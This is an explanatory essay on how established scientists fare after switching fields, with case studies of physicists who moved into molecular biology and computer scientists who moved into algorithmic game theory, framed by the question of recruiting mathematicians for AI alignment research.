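# How well established scientists perform after switching into a new field

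## What does it mean for a scientist to change fields?

Scientists sometimes leave the field where they made their names for another. Physicists who moved into biology in the middle of the twentieth century helped to found molecular biology, and theoretical computer scientists have since worked on problems in economics. Historians have written about such people for decades. More recently, economists and other researchers have used databases of millions of papers and patents to try to measure how good the newcomers' work is and how long they take to produce it.

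Research on scientists who change fields could help an AI company decide whether to hire a famous mathematician or physicist to work on AI alignment. The company would need to know how good the work would be and how soon it would come. AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Part of it consists of experiments on existing systems, and part is theory. At MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, the theoretical work includes formal models of agency and trust and the theory of how to interpret the inner workings of neural networks.

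At least one such hire has already happened. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, and then announced that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety, which includes alignment. Rieger (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, quoted a machine learning professor, Luca Ambrogioni, who compared the move to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager." Tsimerman, by contrast, argued in Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* that nobody yet has the right ideas for a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are comfortable working where nobody knows the answer. Both men are guessing how well mathematical ability transfers to another field, and earlier switches provide some evidence for checking their guesses.

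How quickly a scientist can start contributing to a new field is also a concrete question. Tsimerman has co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. In *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, Hemmadi (2026) reported that it will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, with an initial US$10 million from the funder Coefficient Giving. They will learn from and work with the people who develop the most advanced models. The first full research semester begins in January 2027, and Tsimerman told Be Giant that the institute would get its recruits up to speed "rapidly" on existing theories. A semester, about four months, may be long enough for a professor of algebraic geometry to produce something that alignment researchers can use, or only for an introduction.

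### One paper, a drift, or a switch

Studies of how scientists "change topics" often group together three kinds of move that are worth distinguishing: a single paper on an unfamiliar topic, a gradual drift between neighboring topics, and a field switch. A field switch is a sustained move of a researcher's main work into a field with different problems, literature and methods.

Most of the large-scale evidence concerns single papers. Researchers compare a new paper or patent with its author's earlier work and give it a pivot size, a number from 0 to 1 for how far it lies from that work. They usually find a pivot penalty, meaning that impact falls as pivot size rises. But a paper with a pivot size near 1 may be the first of thirty in the new field or the only one its author ever writes there, and the number is the same either way. Such studies therefore give a fair idea of how much impact a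 scientist loses on a first paper in a new field, but they are a much weaker guide to how the tenth will do.

Most scientists change topics gradually. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn observed that scientists usually work on several problems at once and change direction by adding a problem (which he called accretion), replacing one, or letting one lapse. These small changes add up over a career. Gautheron (2023), in *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape*, cites an analysis of 103,246 physicists over 26 years in which a majority had moved to entirely different topics by the end of their careers, though often within the same general area.

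Gautheron then followed 2,094 high-energy physicists through a difficult period for their subject, when the Large Hadron Collider, the largest particle accelerator ever built, had found nothing beyond what existing theory predicted, while experiments in astrophysics were opening new opportunities. Gautheron compared the vocabulary of the physicists' abstracts from 2000 to 2009 with that of their abstracts from 2015 to 2019. Many had shifted from neutrinos and related subjects to dark matter, and part of string theory had broken up into work on black holes and holography. The effort of learning a new area shaped these shifts, and the physicists tended to move where they could reuse what they already knew. Gautheron uses a separate term, displacement, for replacing one interest with another with little transfer of knowledge, and expected scientists to avoid it because it wastes the knowledge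 they have built up. A mathematician who takes up alignment may have to make much of the change through displacement.

Gautheron's sample includes only physicists with at least five papers in high-energy physics in each period, so it excludes anyone who had left for biology, finance or machine learning. The physicists in the sample were experienced, with a median academic age of 23 years in 2015, and adapted without leaving the field.

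Two other studies examined topic changes over whole careers. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) sorted each scientist's papers into topics and found that most scientists have only a few major ones in a lifetime. Those who switched topics often in their first twelve years had fewer papers and lower average citations. *Become a better you* (2021) found a positive correlation between how much a scientist's direction changed and how much the impact of the work changed. The two results are compatible because switching often early on is different from making a large change of direction over a career. *Become a better you* also notes that the most productive tenth of scientists switch topics less than their peers early on and more later. These findings are all correlations, and success may lead to switching rather than result from it, since a scientist whose work is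 already going well has more freedom to try something else.

The evidence is thinnest on true field switches. It consists mainly of historical cases and the records of small groups such as Fields medalists. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who studied the medalists, use the term "cognitive mobility" for a researcher's movement from one topic area to another, whether brief or permanent. Psychologists' experiments on learning and expertise don't track people who change fields. They test narrower questions relevant to a switch, such as whether an older adult can learn a technical subject or whether skill at one kind of problem helps with another. The direct evidence on permanent moves by eminent scientists, the case an employer cares about most, is therefore mostly biographical, and the statistics come from smaller moves.

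### Four measures of success

Counting papers is the easiest way to judge a move, but probably the worst. Fields publish at very different rates. Two papers a year is respectable in pure mathematics but unremarkable in machine learning, so a switch can raise or lower the count without changing the value of the work. Counting papers also makes time spent learning look like time lost. NBER's *Prizes and Productivity*, a summary of Borjas and Doran's study, attributes about half of the fall in medalists' output after the prize to their greater willingness to try unfamiliar topics, where a paper takes longer to prepare. Whether that fall was a loss depends on what the papers were worth. Alignment researchers also do not always write journal articles. Tsimerman's institute, for example, plans to release some of its results as lecture notes and blog posts, which a tally of publications could miss.

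Citations come closer to measuring value, since they reflect how much other researchers used a piece of work. Older papers have had more time to collect them and some fields cite more heavily than others, so analysts often prefer the hit rate, the share of a person's papers that rank among the most cited of their field and year, usually the top 5 percent. Someone with four of 40 papers in that group has a hit rate of 10 percent, twice the average. The hit rate is still less reliable for people who change fields, because readers in the new field may overlook a good paper by a newcomer they don't know or cite a mediocre one by a newcomer who is famous. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of the main study of the pivot penalty, names the timing of rewards and shifts in what journals prefer as alternative explanations for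 the penalty. It also questions the choice to analyze journals instead of fields. If the reviewer is right, some of the measured penalty reflects how scientists receive credit rather than the quality of their work.

People who hire a Fields medalist hope for a major discovery. One can matter more than a hundred competent papers, and neither a paper count nor a hit rate captures this. But major discoveries are so rare that a few cases can change any statistic, recognition may take decades, and it is often hard to separate the newcomer's contribution from that of colleagues already in the field. Lists of great discoveries by scientists who switched fields also suffer from survivorship bias, because they include only the people for whom switching worked.

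The time to a first useful result matters most to anyone with a deadline, and Tsimerman describes his own work as a race against the growing capabilities of AI. This time is also the hardest outcome to measure. Databases record when a paper appeared, but not when its author began studying the field. Deciding what counts as useful also takes judgment, since a mathematician might fix a colleague's proof in the first month and have no original idea for three years. And people who never produce a useful result have no time to record. If ten scientists enter a field, and four have a result after two years while the other six never do, the average of two years describes only those four and would mislead the next entrant.

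The measures can conflict. For example, a physicist who publishes nothing for five years and then writes the paper that founds a new subfield has done badly on output and speed but better than almost anyone on discovery.

### Comparing like with like

Scientists who change fields differ from those who stay. They may be bolder or more talented, or their old field may have become unproductive. Simply comparing the two groups mixes the effect of changing fields with the effects of these differences, and researchers have a few standard ways to separate them.

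One is to compare a researcher with himself or herself. Suppose that Anna's papers average 40 citations on her home topic and 30 on unfamiliar ones, while Ben's average 10 and 8. Each does worse away from home. But suppose also that Anna writes eight of her ten papers on unfamiliar topics and Ben only two of his ten. Pool all twenty papers, and the unfamiliar ones average 25.6 citations against 16 for the familiar ones, so that straying looks like a fine idea. It looks that way only because Anna, the more cited author, strays more. Statisticians deal with this by adding individual fixed effects to the model:

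*impact of a paper = a constant for its author + b × pivot size + everything else*

The author's constant accounts for whatever stays the same about that person, such as talent or training, so *b* reflects only the differences among each person's own papers. In the example, with pivot size set to 0 for familiar topics and 1 for unfamiliar ones, *b* is −6, the average of Anna's loss of 10 and Ben's loss of 2. The constant cannot account for anything that changes over time. If Anna turns to new topics just as her old ideas run out, the estimated effect of new topics will include a decline that would have happened anyway.

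Difference-in-differences handles part of that problem by bringing in a second group. Imagine that a particle accelerator closes and that its users, who had averaged five papers a year, fall to three. Physicists at accelerators that stayed open fall from five to four over the same years, because the whole subject is slowing. The estimated effect of the closure is the change in the first group minus the change in the second:

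*(3 − 5) − (4 − 5) = −1 paper a year*

This comparison works if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the closure. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they check whether the groups were changing in parallel before the closure. Borjas and Doran made a similar comparison between Fields medalists and prominent mathematicians who had not won the medal.

The closed accelerator would also count as a natural experiment, an event outside the scientists' control that pushes some of them to move and leaves similar people where they were, roughly as a lottery would. A sudden cut in funding can do the same. Natural experiments give the most trustworthy estimates of cause and effect outside the laboratory, but those estimates apply to people who were pushed to move. A mathematician who volunteers for alignment work, presumably with some sense of being suited to it, might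 do better than someone whose laboratory had shut, though volunteers can also misjudge how well the work suits them.

### Established and senior

An established scientist has a reputation among specialists that rests on published results. A senior scientist has also had a long career, and twenty years past the doctorate is a reasonable threshold. Established scientists are often senior, but Tsimerman, at 38 and about fifteen years past his doctorate, is established but not senior. The same is true of most Fields medalists when they win, since the prize goes only to mathematicians under 40. For this reason, NBER warns that prizes awarded later in life may affect their winners differently. Seniority is also specific to a field. Career age, the number of years since a person began working in a field, restarts at zero after a switch.

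Many of the best-known scientists who changed fields were neither established nor senior when they moved. Francis Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson, is a standard example of a physicist who succeeded in biology. He was 31 when he switched, had spent the war designing naval mines, and had neither a doctorate nor a reputation in physics to give up. His career is good evidence that a physicist's training can be useful in biology, but weak evidence about how senior scientists with established reputations perform after switching.

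## What did physicists achieve after moving into biology?

Molecular biology explains heredity and other life processes through the structure and behavior of molecules such as DNA. It developed between the late 1930s and the early 1960s. The table lists eight of the best-known moves from physics into biology, ordered by date. Ages are the year of the move minus the year of birth, and the figures in brackets are years since the move.

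| Physicist | Standing in physics | Move | First solid paper in biology | Major result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Delbrück | Promising young theorist | 1937, age 31 | 1939, growth of bacterial viruses (2) | 1943, random mutation in bacteria (6) |
| Maurice Wilkins | Doctorate and wartime research, little known | 1945, age 29 | 1950, ultraviolet studies of nucleic acids (5) | 1953, X-ray evidence on DNA (8) |
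| Francis Crick | No doctorate | 1947, age 31 | 1950, physical properties of the cell's interior (3) | 1953, double helix (6) |
| Leo Szilard | Eminent, conceived the nuclear chain reaction | 1947, age 49 | 1949, recovery of bacteria from ultraviolet damage (2) | 1950, chemostat (3) |
| Seymour Benzer | New doctorate, semiconductors | 1948, age 27 | 1952, tracking virus growth with ultraviolet light (4) | 1955, map of the inside of a gene (7) |
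| George Gamow | Eminent, radioactive decay and the Big Bang | 1953, age 49 | 1954, a proposed genetic code (1) | None; the code was wrong |
| Walter Gilbert | Assistant professor, theory | 1960, age 28 | 1961, messenger RNA (1) | 1966, isolation of a protein that switches genes off (6) |
| John Hopfield | Established solid-state theorist | about 1970, age 37 | 1973, hemoglobin (3) | 1974, how cells correct copying errors (4) |

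Six of the eight moved in their twenties or thirties, and of those six only Hopfield already had a considerable reputation in physics. Szilard and Gamow, both 49 and about 25 years past their doctorates, were the only senior scientists. The median time from the move was two and a half years to a first solid paper and six years to a major result, excluding Gamow, who never had one. These figures are rough because it takes judgment to decide when a move began and which paper was the first solid one. Delbrück, for example, had studied biology on the side since 1932, and counting from then would make his times seven and eleven years instead of two and six. The list is also subject to survivorship bias.

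### Delbrück's route into biology

Hayes (1993), in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, traces Delbrück's move into biology to 1931, when he was a 24-year-old theoretical physicist visiting Niels Bohr in Copenhagen. Light behaves as a wave in some experiments and as a particle in others, and Bohr held that physics needs both descriptions although they exclude each other. He wondered whether, similarly, locating every molecule in an organism would make it impossible to observe the organism as a living thing. Delbrück found the idea "intriguing and annoying" and decided to learn some biology.

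Delbrück had good prospects in physics. In about four years he worked with or under seven future Nobel laureates in physics, according to *Delbruck*, a profile in Caltech's magazine Engineering and Science. In 1932 he took a job in Berlin as assistant to the nuclear physicist Lise Meitner because the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Biology was nearby. He set up a private discussion group of physicists, which biologists and biochemists soon joined. One member, Karl Zimmer, remembered meeting two or three times a week and talking for ten hours or more.

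In 1935 Delbrück, Zimmer and the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky published a paper on mutation. Delbrück supplied most of the theory. He reasoned that a gene must be an unusually stable molecule, whose atoms rearrange only when something like an X-ray delivers a lot of energy. Few people noticed the paper at the time. The Nazi authorities had judged Delbrück politically too immature for a university career. In 1937 the Rockefeller Foundation offered him a fellowship in biology that he had not applied for, and he left for Caltech.

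Delbrück first tried to study the genetics of fruit flies with Thomas Hunt Morgan's group, the best in the world, but he found its specialized language too hard to master in a reasonable time. Then he missed a seminar on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and asked the speaker, Emory Ellis, about it. Ellis showed him that a single phage multiplying on a layer of bacteria leaves a clear spot visible to the naked eye. Delbrück could count these spots much as a physicist counts particles, and he asked to join the work.

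Ellis already had the materials, the techniques and some growth curves. Delbrück added mathematics, including a way to estimate what fraction of the phages produced spots. Their 1939 paper refined an experiment in which phages infect a bacterial culture all at once and the researcher counts infectious particles over time. The count stays flat, then jumps as the bacteria burst, so the curve gives both the time a phage needs to multiply and the number of offspring. Within two years of reaching Caltech, Delbrück had failed in a crowded specialty and published a lasting method in a nearly empty one. The amount a newcomer must learn before reaching a field's frontier, known as the burden of knowledge, differed greatly between two branches of genetics at the same institution.

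### The fluctuation test

Delbrück got his best-known result with Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee he met at the end of 1940. Luria already worked on phages and had some training in physics. They wanted to know why a few bacteria survive when a virus kills the rest of a culture, and why the survivors' descendants are resistant too. Contact with the virus might make a few bacteria resistant, or those few might have mutated before the virus arrived. Nobody could test this directly, because the only way to identify a resistant bacterium was to add the virus.

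Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, compared the number of resistant bacteria in many separately grown cultures. The earlier a mutation occurs, the more resistant descendants it leaves, so mutation should produce low counts in most cultures and very high counts in a few. Luria had the idea while watching a colleague play a slot machine, which usually pays nothing but occasionally pays a jackpot.

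Robert Robbins gives a small example in an introduction to a reprint of the paper. Eight bacteria each divide three times, which makes eight families of eight. In one family the founder had mutated, so all eight members are resistant. In another the mutation came one division later, so four are. The resistant counts are 0, 8, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1.5. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is

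*(8² + 4²) / 8 − 1.5² = 7.75*

Now suppose that resistance arises only on contact with the virus. The twelve resistant bacteria then fall among the families at random, for instance as 2, 4, 0, 2, 0, 1, 1 and 2. The mean is still 1.5, but the variance is

*(2² + 4² + 2² + 1² + 1² + 2²) / 8 − 1.5² = 1.5*

Rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. A variance far above the mean therefore suggests that the mutations occurred before contact.

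Luria first checked that his counting method did not create variation. Ten samples from one culture had a mean of 16.7 resistant bacteria and a variance of 15, as chance alone would produce. Samples from 20 separate cultures had a mean of 11.35 and a variance of 694. Eleven of the 20 contained no resistant bacteria, and one contained 107.

The same theory also gave a mutation rate. In another experiment, 29 of 87 cultures, about a third, had no resistant bacteria. If *m* is the average number of mutations per culture, the Poisson formula gives the share of cultures with no mutations as *e*^(−*m*), so *m* is about 1.1. Each culture held some 240 million bacteria, so the rate was roughly one mutation for every 200 million bacteria.

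A footnote to the paper credits Delbrück with the theory and Luria with the experiments. Luria sent Delbrück the idea and, according to Hayes, received a full mathematical theory two weeks later. Delbrück's training clearly helped, but he needed a partner who knew which biological question was open and could grow the cultures. They also had some luck. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, note that a different strain of bacteria might have given results that were harder to interpret. Later research has also narrowed the conclusion. Bacteria under stress can raise their own mutation rates, as *What is mutation?* explains, so the test established that resistance can arise before exposure, but not that mutation is always independent of the environment.

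### A three-week way in

Delbrück then made the move easier for others. Phage researchers had mostly used strains they had isolated themselves, so they could not compare results. In 1944 he negotiated what became known as the phage treaty, an agreement to concentrate on seven phages that infect the same strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. A newcomer who learned about one host and a few viruses could now follow most of the important work.

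The next summer he began teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. It ran from July 23 to August 11, 1945, with about nine half-days of experiments and nine of discussion. According to the announcement in the annual report of the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1945), the course required no biology, but applicants took an admission test on handling large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions. In the first session students grew a stock of phage, counted it and isolated a new phage from fecal matter. Later they selected resistant mutants, measured how antibodies inactivate phages, and repeated the growth experiment of Ellis and Delbrück. By the end they had used most of the field's basic techniques.

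Six students enrolled in the course in 1945, among them a professor of bacteriology, several biochemists and an Icelandic physicist, Thorbjörn Sigurgeirsson. By 1947 there were 15. The report of the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1947) lists Szilard, his collaborator Aaron Novick and Philip Morrison, a physicist at Cornell, among them. Sigurgeirsson and Morrison both made their later careers in physics, so even a good introduction did not always lead physicists to switch fields. Hayes reports that at least 30 of the roughly 130 students in the first ten courses, nearly a quarter, became recognized phage workers or bacterial geneticists, but he does not give separate figures for physicists and biologists.

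The course could be short partly because the field was young. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg writes in *Genetic Recombination in Escherichia coli* (1995) that before the Second World War the genetics of microorganisms was "virtually terra incognita", apart from fungi that attack plants. Three weeks of study would not have brought anyone to the frontier of fruit fly genetics, as Delbrück had found at Caltech.

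### Schrödinger's book and the double helix

Many physicists first heard of Delbrück through *What Is Life?* (1944), a short book by Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. It presented the 1935 model of the gene to a wide audience and described the chromosome as an "aperiodic crystal," a solid whose parts do not simply repeat and can therefore carry a coded message. Schrödinger also suggested that the study of life might reveal new laws of physics. Crick, Wilkins and the young biologist James Watson all later mentioned the book's influence on them. Schrödinger did no biological research himself, and the crystallographer Max Perutz complained in 1987 that what was true in the book was not original. Its main effect was to interest talented people in heredity.

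Watson did his doctorate with Luria, and in 1951 he met Crick in Cambridge. Watson knew genetics and phages, and Crick had spent two years learning to infer the shape of large molecules from the patterns that X-rays make when they pass through crystals. Their first model of DNA, late in 1951, had three chains with the phosphate groups on the inside. Rosalind Franklin, a physical chemist at King's College London, saw at once that it was wrong. Part of the error came from Watson misremembering how much water her samples contained.

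Watson and Crick's successful 1953 model of DNA depended heavily on other people's knowledge. Franklin's measurements fixed the dimensions of the helix. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had found that DNA contains equal amounts of the bases adenine and thymine, and of guanine and cytosine. Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared their office, told them that the textbooks showed two of the bases in the wrong form. Crick himself saw that the symmetry of Franklin's crystals meant that the two chains run in opposite directions. He knew this symmetry from his work since leaving physics six years earlier, because the hemoglobin crystals he was studying for his doctorate also had it.

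### The older newcomers

Szilard is the clearest example of a senior physicist who succeeded in biology. He took the phage course at 49, and that summer he and Novick crossed two strains of phage and looked for a correlation between inherited traits. The experiment was inconclusive, but they continued with it and reported in 1951 that a virus can carry the outer properties of one strain and the genes of another.

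By then Szilard and Novick had built the chemostat, a vessel into which fresh nutrient drips at a steady rate while the same volume of culture flows out. The bacteria settle at a growth rate that replaces those washed away, so an experimenter can keep them growing for as long as needed. Luria had wanted to measure whether the proportion of resistant bacteria rises with time, as the mutation theory predicts, but could not keep cultures growing steadily for long enough. Szilard and Novick used the chemostat to follow mutants for many generations and found a steady rise. Biologists still use the device. To get this far, Szilard needed three years, a collaborator who was also new to biology, and an introduction designed for people like them. He produced little afterward, partly because he spent much of his time on arms control.

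Hopfield had a strong reputation when he turned to biology at about 37, but he was only some twelve years past his doctorate. In 1974 he explained how cells copy genetic information more accurately than simple chemistry seems to allow. Suppose that an enzyme accepts a wrong molecule once in every hundred attempts. If the cell then spends energy to make a second, independent check, the error rate falls to

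*1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000*

In the late 1970s, Hopfield moved again, into neuroscience, where he did his better-known work. He was then in his mid-forties and about 20 years past his doctorate. His 1982 model of memory treats a network of simple neurons much as physicists treat a collection of interacting magnets, and it earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Szilard and Hopfield show that senior scientists can do important work soon after switching fields. However, both found problems unusually well suited to their existing skills, and an employer cannot judge from two cases how often that happens.

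### Gamow's code and Delbrück's fungus

The physicist George Gamow entered biology within months of the discovery of the double helix. He asked how a sequence of four kinds of base in DNA could specify the 20 kinds of amino acid that make up proteins. Two bases per amino acid would give only 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, so the code had to use at least three, which give 64.

Gamow then proposed that amino acids fit into diamond-shaped holes along the helix, with a base at each corner. Two of the corners hold a matching pair, and there are two kinds of pair. The other two corners can hold any of the four bases, which gives ten combinations if order does not matter. There are therefore 2 × 10 = 20 kinds of hole, the same as the number of amino acids.

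The match was a coincidence. Neighboring holes share bases, so under Gamow's scheme some amino acids could never sit next to each other, but real proteins contain sequences that it forbids. In 1957 the biologist Sydney Brenner ruled out all three-base codes that overlap in this way. Two biochemists, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, identified the first word of the real code in 1961. They added an artificial RNA made of a single repeated base to a bacterial extract and observed which amino acid the extract linked into a chain. Gamow published within a year, faster than anyone else in the table, but his answer was wrong. He still made a valuable contribution by posing the question clearly and drawing able people to it, including Crick.

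Delbrück's later record was mixed. *Max Ludwig Henning Delbruck (1906–1981)*, an encyclopedia entry, describes his doubts about Watson and Crick's account of how DNA copies itself. He proposed an alternative in 1954, but an experiment by Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl later supported Watson and Crick. By then Delbrück had left phage research to others and taken up *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose stalks bend toward light. He hoped it would help explain the senses as phage had helped explain heredity.

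He worked on it from 1953 until his death in 1981 and organized workshops that attracted more than 100 people. The group gathered good evidence about which kind of molecule detects the light, but it did not discover how the fungus turns light into growth. Hayes points out that nobody had made a major breakthrough on this problem in other organisms either. Hayes also reports a colleague's criticism that the group neglected the fungus's genetics and biochemistry in the early years and produced many models with little experimental support.

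Benzer made a comparable change at about the same stage of life and did better. In his mid-forties he left phage for the genetics of behavior, and in 1971 he and his student Ronald Konopka reported mutations that alter the fruit fly's daily clock. Geneticists had been developing tools for the fruit fly for 60 years, whereas *Phycomyces* took months to complete a sexual cycle and was poorly suited to genetic analysis. The choice of organism probably mattered more than any difference in ability between the two men.

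### How much credit belongs to physics?

Historians disagree about how much the physicists' ideas contributed. Donald Fleming's *Émigré Physicists and the Biological Revolution* (1968), which concentrates on Szilard, Schrödinger and Delbrück, gives those ideas a leading part. According to Fleming, the physicists brought the ambition to find simple, general explanations of life. The best evidence for this view is the quality of the phage experiments. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent, whom Hayes quotes, credited the phage group with new standards of experimental design and reasoning that settled disputes at least ten years old.

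The sociologist Nicholas Mullins put more weight on organization. *The Development of a Scientific Specialty* (1972) follows the phage group as it grew from a few correspondents into a recognized specialty with its own students, meetings and training. The treaty and the summer course fit this explanation well, and so does the group's makeup. Hayes reports that up to 1953 about as many recruits came from the biological sciences as from the physical sciences, so a physics degree was evidently not necessary for good work on phage.

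Biochemists also have a strong claim. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues published good chemical evidence that DNA carries hereditary traits. Delbrück had known of the work since 1943, but he and Luria did not pursue it. Luria later admitted that they were "not thinking biochemically" and had reacted against biochemistry, perhaps unconsciously. Others shared this attitude. *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape* describes Delbrück's followers and the chemists around Arthur Kornberg as two groups that hardly exchanged information, although both were responsible for the revolution. Geneticists had also prepared the way. Hermann Muller had suggested phage as a model for the gene in 1922, when Delbrück was still at school.

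Delbrück was drawn into biology by the idea that living cells might have features that atomic physics could not explain. He was still suggesting this in 1949, but he turned out to be wrong. Molecular biologists never found any such features, and ordinary chemistry was enough. This counts against the claim that the content of physics transformed biology, but much less against the value of a physicist's habits and mathematics. Physics also produced X-ray diffraction, electron microscopes and radioactive labels, which people with no background in the subject learned to use.

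Evelyn Fox Keller argued in *Physics and the Emergence of Molecular Biology* (1990) that physicists also lent biology their prestige, which was very high after the atomic bomb. Watson supports her argument when he recalls that Schrödinger's book had made Delbrück a "legendary figure" to him. The *Phycomyces* workshops suggest that prestige can attract students and money to a newcomer's program whether or not the program is sound.

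Much of the money came from the Rockefeller Foundation. Lily Kay argued in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) that the Foundation's funding and aims strongly influenced which kinds of biology flourished at Caltech and elsewhere. Delbrück's career supports her argument. The Foundation paid for his visit to Bohr and his years at Caltech, and from 1940 it covered half his salary as a physics instructor at Vanderbilt University on condition that he could spend half his time on biology. It also helped fund the 1943 paper. Pnina Abir-Am was more critical of the Foundation in *The Discourse of Physical Power and Biological Knowledge in the 1930s* (1982). She argued that it favored the transfer of techniques from physics and chemistry over new biological ideas, and cited its refusal to build an institute for a group of theoretically minded biologists around Joseph Needham in Cambridge.

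The dispute is unlikely to end, because nobody can test what would have happened without the physicists or without the money. But the Foundation's role in the careers of individual scientists is fairly clear. Delbrück needed years of support before he had results in biology to justify it, and a fellowship of a few months would have run out while he was still struggling with fruit flies.

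## How did theoretical computer scientists fare in economics and game theory?

The physicists who did well in biology took a median of six years to reach a major result. Some theoretical computer scientists who turned to economics in the late 1990s seem to have needed less time, mainly because they had less to learn. Theoretical computer scientists use mathematical proof to study what computers can calculate and how many steps the calculations take. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each person's outcome depends on what others choose, and economists use it to analyze markets, auctions and bargaining. Between 1999 and 2006, a small group of computer scientists combined the two subjects into a new one, algorithmic game theory.

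Theoretical computer scientists turned to economics because of the internet. Network designers had usually assumed that every machine would follow instructions unless it was faulty or malicious. In *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, Nisan and Ronen (2001) pointed out that this was no longer a safe assumption, because machines on the internet belong to different owners, who will program them for their own benefit. For example, a company might stop forwarding other people's data once the traffic became heavy enough to cost it money. The computer scientists therefore borrowed economists' existing theory of self-interested behavior.

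### The cost of selfish behavior

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, asked how much performance a network loses when nobody coordinates its users. They assumed that the users reach a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no one can gain by changing only their own choice. In their simplest example, two users each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links. If both choose by tossing a coin, neither can do better by choosing differently. Half the time they pick the same link, which then carries two units, and half the time they pick different links. The expected load on the busier link is

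*1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/2*

A coordinator would give each user a separate link, and each link would carry a load of 1, so the ratio is 3/2. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that two identical links never produce a worse ratio, however many users share them. For more links, their upper and lower bounds were far apart, but other computer scientists had closed the gap by the end of 2001.

Papadimitriou later named this ratio the price of anarchy. Computer scientists already used similar ratios to measure what an algorithm loses by not knowing the future or by having too little computing time. The price of anarchy was new in that it measured the loss from a lack of coordination.

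Roughgarden and Tardos applied the idea to traffic. Suppose that many drivers travel between two towns joined by two roads. One road always takes an hour. The other takes a fraction of an hour equal to the fraction of drivers on it. The second road is never slower than the first, so everyone takes it, and everyone spends an hour. If a planner instead sends a share *x* of the drivers along the second road, the average time is

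*x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = 1 − x + x²*

The average travel time is lowest when *x* is 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Selfish driving therefore takes 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3 times as long as the best plan.

The economist Arthur Pigou had described a similar pair of roads in 1920, and researchers had been calculating traffic equilibria since the 1950s. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) added a proof that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 in any network, whatever its size or layout, if the delay on each road is a linear function of its traffic.

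The theorem also established how much harm a well-known paradox could do. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered that a new road can slow everyone down. In one example, drivers choose between two routes, each made up of one road that always takes an hour and one whose time in hours equals the share of drivers on it. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes an hour and a half. An instant shortcut is then built that lets drivers use both variable roads and neither fixed one. Everyone takes it, so each variable road takes an hour and the trip takes two. Travel time has risen by a factor of 4/3, the most that any new road can cause when delays are linear.

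If delays rise faster than linearly, the ratio can grow without limit. If the second of Pigou's roads takes *x*¹⁰ hours, everyone still uses it and spends an hour, but a planner who sent 79 percent of the drivers that way would cut the average to about 0.28 hours, a ratio of 3.5. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that even in such cases, selfish drivers never spend more time in total than a planner would need to move twice as many drivers.

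### Getting honest answers

Nisan and Ronen worked on mechanism design, the part of economics that designs rules to lead self-interested people to a desired result. The best-known method came from three economists, William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, between 1961 and 1973. Suppose company A can carry a message at a true cost of $3 and company B at $5. The sender asks both for their costs, hires the one that reports the lower cost and pays it the amount the other reported. A receives $5 and makes a $2 profit. Claiming a cost of $4 would not change the payment, and claiming $6 would lose the job, so A has no reason to lie. Nisan and Ronen showed how the same method can find the cheapest path across a large network in which each connection has a different owner.

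The method works when the goal is to minimize total cost, but computer scientists often have other goals, such as dividing tasks among machines so that the last task finishes as early as possible. Suppose there are ten tasks and ten machines, and one machine needs 59 minutes for any task while the others need 60. Minimizing total cost, which here is total machine time, gives all ten tasks to the fastest machine. It finishes after 590 minutes, whereas giving each machine one task would take 60 minutes.

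Nisan and Ronen proved that with *n* machines, the economists' method never produces a schedule more than *n* times as long as the best one. They also proved that no method that makes honesty the best policy without using randomness can guarantee a factor below 2, and they conjectured that no such method can guarantee a factor below *n*. George Christodoulou, Elias Koutsoupias and Annamária Kovács proved the conjecture in 2023.

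The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method also requires finding the exact best outcome, which may take even a fast computer too long in a large auction of related items. Computer scientists normally settle for an approximate answer in such cases, but Nisan and Ronen showed that this usually breaks the method, because participants can then gain by lying. Designing rules that are fast to compute and give participants no reason to lie became a main subject of the new field.

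### Equilibria that are hard to find

In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random. His proof gives no fast way to find one. Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete, which means a fast method for it would also solve a huge range of other problems whose answers are easy to check. Papadimitriou and two colleagues explained that this approach does not work for finding equilibria, because it relies on some cases having no solution, and every such game has an equilibrium.

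Papadimitriou had defined a more suitable class of problems, called PPAD, in 1994. Its standard problem is like searching a huge building in which each room has at most one entrance and one exit. Someone starts in a room with an exit but no entrance and has to find another room where a path begins or ends. Following the exits eventually leads to a dead end, since no room can be entered twice. But if each room's number has 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ rooms. The walk may pass through most of them, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

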